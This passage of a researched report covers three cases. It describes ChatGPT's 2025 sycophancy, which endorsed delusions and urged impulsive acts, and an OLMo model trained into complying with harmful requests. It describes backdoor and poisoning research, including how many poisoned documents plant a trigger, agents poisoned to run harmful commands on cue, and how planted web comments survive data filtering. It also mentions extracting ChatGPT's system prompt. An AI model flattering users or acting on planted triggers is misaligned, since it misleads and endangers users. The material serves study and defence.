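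The main dispute was over consent. The apps' privacy policies listed "new service development" among the uses of people's data, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The regulator decided that users could not have foreseen from those words that their private chats would be used in a chatbot, and that the company had therefore used the data beyond its original purpose. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* quotes the regulator's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, as acknowledging that even experts disagreed about the case.

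Every chat also included at least one person besides the user who uploaded it to Science of Love. That user could perhaps agree to the use of their own messages, but not the other person's. Kim Borami, a lawyer interviewed by Yonhap, said that Scatter Lab had no consent from these third parties and that this could be an invasion of privacy. The regulator's figure of 600,000 includes only users, so Scatter Lab probably took messages from more people than that.

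Other violations had nothing to do with Luda's replies. In *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, Jo reports that Scatter Lab used information about people's sex lives without separate consent and failed to destroy the data of users who had left. The company, which had set no age limit for its apps, also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their guardians' consent.

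Checking where the messages came from would have uncovered most of this before training began. The developer would have had to ask who wrote each message, what that person had agreed to, and whether they were a child or had since closed their account. It had no good answers for most of the 9.4 billion sentences, so an honest check would have stopped the project or left a much smaller dataset.

But consent would not have prevented Luda's hateful replies, since couples who willingly donated their chats could have made the same remarks about lesbians. None of the eight violations concerned hateful replies, because the regulator was applying a privacy law. A company could have complied fully with that law and still released a chatbot that insulted minorities.

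### The civil case

The penalty came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users, but none of it was paid to them as compensation. About 400 people brought a class action, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025.

Scatter Lab argued that it had pseudonymised the data, meaning it had altered or removed details that identify people, and that it did not need consent because training Luda was scientific research. The court rejected both arguments, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*.

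Park argued in 2021 that the law should not punish a company for missing some personal details when it pseudonymises free text, unless it acted with intent or gross negligence. Finding every detail is very difficult in practice, so this seems reasonable for a developer who has made a serious attempt. It helps Scatter Lab less, because the regulator found that the company took no measures to pseudonymise its training data.

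The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won. Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal. If the ruling stands, skipping the consent check could cost Scatter Lab far more than the regulator's penalty. Even the lowest award, paid to all 600,000 users, would total 60 billion won.

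### The relaunch

In January 2021 Scatter Lab decided to discard the reply store and the conversation model once the investigations ended. It kept the original chats from the apps, except those of users who asked for deletion. In the interview *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, the company said it was asking Science of Love users for consent again, removing identifying details more strictly than the government suggested, and having outside experts evaluate the process.

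Luda 2.0, officially launched in October 2022, changed how the chatbot replied. A model called Luda Gen 1 wrote each sentence itself, and Scatter Lab blocked it from sending sentences that people had written, according to Lee in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training*. The company also pseudonymised the training data and added a system to detect and penalise abusive users.

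Blocking human-written sentences directly addresses the most serious problem with the old design, since Luda could no longer send a stranger's message word for word. It gives less protection to personal details in general, because a model that has memorised an address can put it in a new sentence. It does not by itself prevent prejudice, which a model can learn from chats and express in its own words. Yoon also notes that developers can control a bot that picks from stored replies by cleaning those replies, whereas a bot that writes its own is harder to control and needs extra safety training.

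The main evidence that the changes worked comes from Scatter Lab, which checked a random sample of replies from a three-week trial and found 99.56% of them safe, against a target of 99%. There is no matching figure for the first Luda, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The remaining 0.44% still matters for a companion that people talk to all day, because a user who received 300 replies would get one or two unsafe ones on average.

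A random sample is also a poor way to check whether a companion bot insults minorities, the fault that made Luda notorious, because most messages to such a bot are about dinner, work or the weekend. Suppose one message in 500 asks about a minority, and the bot answers each of these with an insult. If all its other replies are safe, it scores 99.8% and passes. Scatter Lab would have needed a separate score for questions about minorities, based on enough of them to show how often the bot failed.

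## The ChatGPT update that learned to flatter

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it praised whatever they typed. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

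Researchers call this sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of truth or good judgement. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes replies that endorsed harmful and delusional statements. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of the model the next day.

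Nobody had attacked the model. OpenAI put much of the blame on its use of ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### How ratings become rewards

In the reward stage of training, OpenAI combines several scores, called reward signals, for each reply. These scores measure whether the reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

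A reward model learned from preference data supplies some of these scores. If raters compare replies $a$ and $b$, developers commonly assume that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

and adjust the rewards $r$ until these probabilities match the raters' choices. If raters pick $a$ three times out of four, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The calculation is the same whether they picked $a$ because it was true or because it was flattering.

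A thumbs-up rates only one reply, so the reward model learns to predict whether a user will like a given reply. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CleanRM* that companies can collect these ratings easily because users don't have to compare several replies. But a user who likes a flattering reply usually hasn't seen an honest one, and may not learn until much later whether the advice was good.

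Suppose a user writes, "I've got the flu, so I'm taking some leftover antibiotics to clear it." An honest reply explains that antibiotics don't work on flu, while a flattering one congratulates the user on taking charge of their health. The rewards and weights below are invented because OpenAI has not published the ones it used.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
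| Thumbs signal | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total with the main signal only | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total with half the weight on each signal | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The flattering reply wins once the thumbs signal has more than three-eighths of the weight, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher. OpenAI similarly said that the changes in the real update had together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

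A small difference in reward can have a large effect on behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this training, in which the final probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a reply's probability before this stage, and $k$ measures how strongly training favors replies with higher reward. If the two replies start out equally likely and $k = 10$, the flattering one ends up with a probability of 5% under the main signal alone. Under the mixed signal it ends up with 73%, although its reward is only 0.1 higher than the other reply's.

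### When reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether real reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer the user thought might be right. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each prompt, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

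The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more replies made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The same training method can therefore reduce flattery on one question and increase it on another, so an average score over many questions is a poor safeguard.

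Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons do collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt. Hiring independent raters would help, though they may also favour a reply that seems kind.

The paper's proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. In the antibiotics example, the smallest penalty that meets the paper's condition is 0.1. This makes the two rewards equal and cuts the flattering reply's probability from 73% to 50%, its level before this stage of training. The probability doesn't reach the 5% that the main signal would have achieved, because the method is designed only to stop training from making sycophancy worse. The method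 also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a reply merely accepts the user's framing.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the April update and chose a handful that scored well on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which small groups of users tried the candidates. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

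The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups and then counted thumbs-ups as a sign of success. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. A larger trial would have measured the same preference more precisely without showing whether the advice was good.

The other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users seeking help to cause harm. OpenAI's behaviour rules already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

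People who tried the model by hand noticed a problem, but accounts differ on how specific they were. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was slightly off and some were more worried about its tone and style, but hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these reports are right, OpenAI had a clearer warning than its public account suggests.

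OpenAI released the update because the people in the trial liked it, and later said the release was "the wrong call". Staff could have tested the experts' doubts directly, for example by giving the old and new models the same hundred bad plans and counting how many each endorsed.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results are good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In training, it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

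GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems. But OpenAI still had a commercial reason to please users. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

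### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment". It said that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked useful alone but may have caused sycophancy in combination. The most direct way to check this explanation is to retrain the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but OpenAI didn't publish results from such a test or the reward weights.

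Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges users had liked. This matches the company's public explanation but doesn't independently confirm it, because both came from OpenAI's own investigation.

Outsiders could examine ChatGPT's replies, and they could also trick it into revealing its system prompt, the instructions it was given. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) compares the wording before and after OpenAI's first fix. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI later said the old phrase had not caused the problem, although it looked like an obvious cause, and other observers noted that it had been in the prompt for much longer.

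The new prompt was a temporary measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman (2025) that a model instructed not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious.

The thumbs signal probably isn't the whole explanation. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 27 April that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic. The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was one of them. If the company added the signal only in April, something else had already made the model flattering. But OpenAI's first account described thumbs ratings as part of how it teaches its models in general. Perhaps an earlier version gave them less weight or used them in another form, but the company hasn't explained.

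The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was available for less than a week before OpenAI went back to the March version, so it can't account for most of these cases, which continued through the spring and summer.

### Finding the bad labels

Researchers can run the missing experiment on models whose training data is public. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the data and intermediate versions of its OLMo models, so outsiders can change one part of the training and measure the effect.

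Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Before preference training, the model refused a request to write false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". The same happened with other harmful requests that included formatting instructions.

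To find the cause, the researchers looked for training pairs that pushed the model in the same direction. They represented each reply by the average of the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. For 150 harmful prompts, they subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's compliant reply. The average of these differences was a vector $v$. They then gave every preference pair a score:

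$$s_i = \cos\left(v,\; h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^+$ the preferred reply, $y_i^-$ the rejected one, and $h$ the average activations. The cosine is close to 1 when the two differences point the same way. In the five highest-scoring pairs, the preferred reply complied with a crude or abusive request and the rejected reply refused it.

The training set contained 378,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways, retrained the model each time and tested it on 120 harmful prompts taken from real conversations.

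| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful replies | Side effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 most suspect pairs | 63% | Slightly more needless refusals |
| Switch the labels of those pairs | 78% | Slightly more needless refusals, slightly worse maths |
| Remove every pair involving four of the models that wrote the replies | 84% | No clear loss in maths |

Switching probably works better than removal because it gives the model an example of a good answer, which is also why replacement beat deletion in the Optimus experiments. Dropping four models produced a larger gain but may have required discarding far more data. Twenty models wrote the replies, and if each pair drew on two of them at random, removing four would eliminate about 37% of the pairs, while removing the 30,000 suspect pairs would eliminate 8%.

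GPT-4o, not a human rater, chose these labels by scoring the replies against a rubric. The best reply became the preferred one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. A grader that rewards following instructions might score a harmful reply of the right length above a refusal, though Xiao and Aranguri didn't test this explanation. Other labels wrongly favoured a refusal. In one pair, the preferred reply refused to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Switching labels therefore requires judging which requests should be refused.

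Once the researchers had built $v$, scoring every pair cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $500 for having another language model judge them. But the researchers had to know which behaviour to look for. Tracing bad examples may also be less reliable elsewhere. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) found that for most behaviours, removing traced fine-tuning examples worked no better than removing random ones.

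### Correcting labels that many people agree on

Some labels are harmful because developers use them to answer a question the raters weren't asked. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined two widely used preference sets, using GPT-4o-mini to judge safety. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because the label marks the safer of two replies even when both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe, because raters often rejected a reply for being less helpful. Only 11.8% of all pairs had a safe preferred reply and an unsafe rejected one, so keeping only those pairs would discard most of the data.

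Raters may also prefer harmful answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to describe in words what a preference dataset rewards. They found that users of LMArena, where the public votes on chatbots' replies, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

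Many repair methods look instead for labels that don't fit the rest. *RLTHF* (2025) switched the labels that conflicted with a reward model's scores (25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in a set of text summaries) and produced better chatbots. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) detected 70% of wrongly switched labels when the errors were subtle and 98% when they were clear. *Users as Annotators* (2025) ranks users by how attentive they seem and drops the least attentive, though a strict cut-off can leave too little data.

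These methods are better at correcting careless labels than labels that reward flattery. If most users like being told that antibiotics will cure their flu, a method that trusts the majority might switch the label from a user who preferred the truth, as if it were a mistake.

Pan and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often ordinary ratings are wrong for each kind of reply. Let $\mu$ be the chance that a good reply gets a thumbs-down, and $\nu$ the chance that a bad reply gets a thumbs-up. With a thumbs-up recorded as $r = 1$ and a thumbs-down as $r = 0$, the corrected rating is

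$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

Suppose 20% of good replies get a thumbs-down ($\mu = 0.2$) and 40% of bad replies get a thumbs-up ($\nu = 0.4$). A thumbs-up then counts as 1.5 and a thumbs-down as −1. Bad replies average $0.4 \times 1.5 - 0.6 = 0$ and good ones average $0.8 \times 1.5 - 0.2 = 1$, so the errors cancel out over many ratings.

The trusted labels would have to come from people who can recognise bad advice, because asking more users would only repeat their bias. The correction also requires $\mu + \nu$ to be less than 1, so a thumbs-up must still be some evidence of a good reply. That may not hold when a user is badly mistaken and wants to hear that they are right.

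## Poisoned web pages: how few are needed and how many survive data cleaning

GPT-4o learned to flatter from ratings by people with ChatGPT accounts, whereas pretraining text comes mostly from the open web, where anyone can publish a page or comment on someone else's. The danger depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model's answers and how much planted text survives the cleaning developers do before training. Researchers have measured both, but with different kinds of poison, so the results are harder to combine than they seem.

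### Seventy-two poisoned models

Souly and colleagues got their figure of 250 documents by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a fixed computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and trained three models for each test, using different random seeds.

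The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. As a share of the 260 billion tokens that the largest models read, that is

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016$$

or 0.00016%. In terms of books, it is about three novels in a library of nearly two million.

To judge whether the trigger worked, the researchers used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives the $n$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

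$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right)$$

The researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of the output. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text became noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

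The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training for each model size, after about the same number of poisoned documents.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed training from the halfway point of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose makers had published its intermediate versions. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same batch (the group of examples a model learns from in one step). This may be because the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

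Gibberish and sudden switches to German are more nuisances than dangers, but the researchers chose them because they can be measured during pretraining. A model that hasn't had safety training will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger, so harmful output at that stage wouldn't show whether the trigger had worked.

### Fine-tuning with a few bad examples

The fine-tuning experiments tested a more harmful backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, so that it refused harmful requests unless the trigger came with them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. The formula they fitted to the results was

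$$\text{success rate} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of one half, it gives about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore costs the attacker three more examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow.

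The threshold also depends on settings that the attacker may not know. When the researchers planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they varied the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each step. Reaching 80% success took 90 poisoned examples out of 1,000 at the lowest learning rate, but only 20 at the highest.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that diluting a poisoned fine-tuning set with clean examples can make a backdoor stronger. In some cases, a small set of poisoned examples failed to plant a backdoor on its own but planted a reliable one when the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same task and format.

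Suppose that in a handful of customer-service chats, every customer mentions Christmas and every reply is rude. If a model is trained only on these chats, its data doesn't show whether the rudeness goes with Christmas or with customer service in general. If the developer adds chats in which customers don't mention Christmas and the replies are polite, the data links the rudeness to Christmas. *SilentCall* reports a related effect, in which harmless examples kept a backdoor's behavior from appearing when the trigger was absent. A reviewer who reads each example separately could miss this, because the harm depends on how the examples combine.

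### What later training removes

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia experiment, the German backdoor faded slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps on clean text. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, and they couldn't explain why. In the Llama experiment, when all the poisoned examples came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

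Examples that correct the bad behaviour work much faster. Souly and colleagues imitated safety training by giving the poisoned models questions in German with answers in English. A hundred of these cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5-Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew that the unwanted behaviour was writing in German. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can target it this precisely only by luck, or if ordinary safety training already covers the harm.

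Souly and colleagues say they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the full training of a modern chatbot. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested this with agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer. The team poisoned the pretraining text so that the finished agent would run a harmful command on cue. They then fine-tuned the models, trained them on preferences and rewarded them for completing tasks, all with clean data.

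With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the behaviour survived all of this. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 52% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 600 million. This trend is worrying because the leading models are far larger. But the poisoned text came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues used.

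With 250 documents, the same attack failed at every model size. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. So 250 documents can be enough to teach a freshly pretrained model a simple behaviour, but there is no evidence that they can make a finished model take a harmful action.

### When the share matters

A model can also suffer from poison that has no trigger, such as corrupted text that makes all of its predictions a little worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this damage by training pairs of models that were identical except that one had read poisoned text. They compared the two models' perplexity on clean text:

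$$\Delta = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. Halving the rate halves the damage if $a$ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if $a$ is 2. The measured exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

This is odd because the simplest theory predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Training on clean data moves the parameters towards the bottom of a valley, where height represents the model's error. A little poison shifts the bottom by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the bottom of a smooth valley, height rises with the square of the distance, so the extra error should be proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Halder and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth model of this kind gives a whole-number exponent, so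 the explanation must involve something less smooth.

They suggest that rare examples are responsible. Much of what a model can learn comes from unusual text, and it can't learn from unusual text without also becoming more exposed to unusual poison. Suppose a learner limits the influence of any one example to a ceiling $\tau$. Raising the ceiling reduces the error from ignoring rare but genuine examples, which shrinks in proportion to $\tau^{-\beta}$. It also increases the error from poison, which grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the fine-tuning formula.) The two errors balance when

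$$\tau^{-\beta} = \varepsilon\,\tau^{\gamma}, \quad\text{so}\quad \tau = \varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

At that point, each error is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$. The damage is proportional to the square of the error, so $a = 2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)$. For example, if $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, then $a = 4/3$, and cutting the poisoning rate tenfold reduces the damage by a factor of about 22 instead of 100.

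The exponent $a$ also depends on how much clean data there is. Halder and colleagues solved one version of their model exactly and found that $a$ is 1 when clean data is plentiful and 1/2 when it is scarce. Removing 99% of the poison would remove 99% of the damage in the first case but only 90% in the second. When clean data is scarce, a rare feature may have only one or two clean examples, and a single poisoned one can outweigh them.

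The theory describes a simple statistical model, and applying it to real language models assumes that limited training time works like the ceiling $\tau$. The experiments also used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies, so nobody knows whether the law holds at 0.00016%. If it did, with an exponent of 1, the general damage at that rate would be about 6,000 times smaller than at 1%. This fits Souly and colleagues' results with Pythia, where the poisoned model scored within one percentage point of the clean one on standard tests, so a developer would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor from those scores.

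### From a comment to the training set

All these experiments put the poison straight into the training data. On the real web, a planted text has to be on a page that a crawler visits, and then survive the cleaning. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how likely this is for text in public comment sections. They used the cleaning process behind Dolma 3, the open dataset on which Ai2 trains its OLMo models.

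Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

The vertical bar means "given that". A page is injectable if outsiders can add text to it, and that text is captured if it remains after software converts the page to plain text.

Graf and colleagues took stored pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the altered pages through the data-cleaning process. They posted nothing on real websites. Of the 181,857 pages they examined, 3.4% had a comment section.

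A stored page is mostly code, so the next step is text extraction. A program keeps the main text and discards menus, buttons and standard notices. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments, though it could easily have discarded them too.

The pages then face a series of filters. Simple rules reject pages from blocked sites and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. Only 28.8% passed these. The English filter keeps a page if a small classifier is at least 65% sure of the language and the page contains at least two very common English words. It passed 40.4% of the remainder. Finally, a quality classifier scores the writing and compares the score with a threshold for the page's topic, and 47.1% of the remaining pages passed. The process also removes duplicate documents, but this made no difference here. Together, the filters let through

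$$0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5% of the pages. The table follows a million randomly chosen pages through the whole process.

| Stage | Pages left |
| --- | --- |
| Pages in the crawl | 1,000,000 |
| Have a comment section | 34,000 |
| Planted comment survives text extraction | 24,400 |
| Pass the simple rules | 7,000 |
| Pass the English filter | 2,800 |
| Pass the quality filter | 1,300 |

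About 0.13% of attempts therefore succeed, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would need roughly 190,000 attempts. This is less work than it sounds, because every page in the crawl counts as an attempt, and only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have a comment section.

The 3.4% includes sites that require an account to comment, which makes the attack harder. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that 23% accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the number of attempts would rise to about 820,000. The researchers' own estimate is 100,000 to a million attempts, which allows for a lower success rate than they measured.

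They also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than Wikipedia's 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3. This comparison makes the threat look larger than it is, because to reach 0.13% an attacker would have to comment on every page in the crawl that allows it. The 0.13% is also a share of raw pages, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of cleaned documents.

### Why the filters miss planted comments

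The planted text barely affected whether pages passed the filters. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time and pages with planted comments 5.5%. Graf and colleagues don't consider the difference significant. The quality classifier gives one score to the whole page, so a bad comment can pass if it is on the same page as a long, well-written article. In one test, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter.

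Attackers seem to gain little by refining their comments. The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, using the results of earlier attempts, and the survival rate did not rise significantly. Whether a comment survives data cleaning probably depends mostly on the page around it, which the attacker doesn't control.

Advertisements seem to be a poor way to plant poisoned text, although anyone can pay to put them on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues found no advertisers' text in more than a million advertising slots from Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a visitor's browser runs a small program, and Common Crawl's software doesn't run it. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the advertisements appeared, but usually inside a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read.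 The little text they could extract was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents. Harmful answers survived in 70%, but their trigger phrases survived in under 7%. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65%.

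Rewriting thus protects fairly well against triggers but poorly against false claims. It may make false claims harder to spot later, because it gives a stranger's clumsy comment the tone of an encyclopaedia.

These results make the figure of 190,000 attempts less reliable. It combines a survival rate for short, fluent comments with a threshold that Souly and colleagues measured using long documents full of gibberish. At about 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the poison in the original experiment. Nobody has shown that so little text can poison a model, and gibberish would almost disappear from pages that a developer rewrites.

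### Planting a preference

Graf and colleagues also tested how planted comments affect a model. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text containing comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions and answers, used 40 as poison and kept 20 for testing. They then compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's company with the probability it gave to the same answer with the names swapped.

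The clean model with 1.3 billion parameters favoured the attacker's company 52.5% of the time, close to chance. A model of the same size with 0.1% of its training tokens poisoned did so 71.5% of the time, a shift of 19 points. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on clean conversations and safety examples, the difference shrank to 2.6 points. The table gives the shift at each model size, in percentage points.

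| Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so a shift of 2.6 points equals one or two answers out of 60. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, the shift in the largest model was slightly negative. It's therefore unclear whether any of the preference survived fine-tuning in that model. The test also compared probabilities, so it doesn't measure how often a user asking about cars would have received the attacker's answer.

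Fine-tuning removed more of the effect from larger models, whereas *Agentic Backdoors* found the opposite. The two teams measured different things, since one planted a general preference and the other an action tied to a cue. The agents also had 32 chances to misbehave on each prompt. Until someone plants both kinds of poison in the same models, it would be rash to assume that size protects a model or makes the problem worse.

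Even with 0.001% of tokens poisoned, the largest model shifted by 11.2 points before fine-tuning, while the smallest shifted by 3. One likely reason for the difference is that each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same poisoning rate gave the largest model twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest.

The 65-million-parameter model, poisoned at 0.01%, read about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model, poisoned at 0.001%, read about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. The shifts are similar although the poisoning rates differ tenfold, which suggests that, for preferences too, the number of poisoned tokens may matter more than their share of the training data. Another pair fits this pattern less well, as the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16 points after 600,000 poisoned tokens and the 1.3-billion-parameter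 model by 11.2 after 520,000.

At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, an attacker would need to get about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments, into the largest model's training data. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, that would take about 8 million attempts. Fine-tuning would then mostly remove the preference this creates.

### Do 250 documents change a belief?

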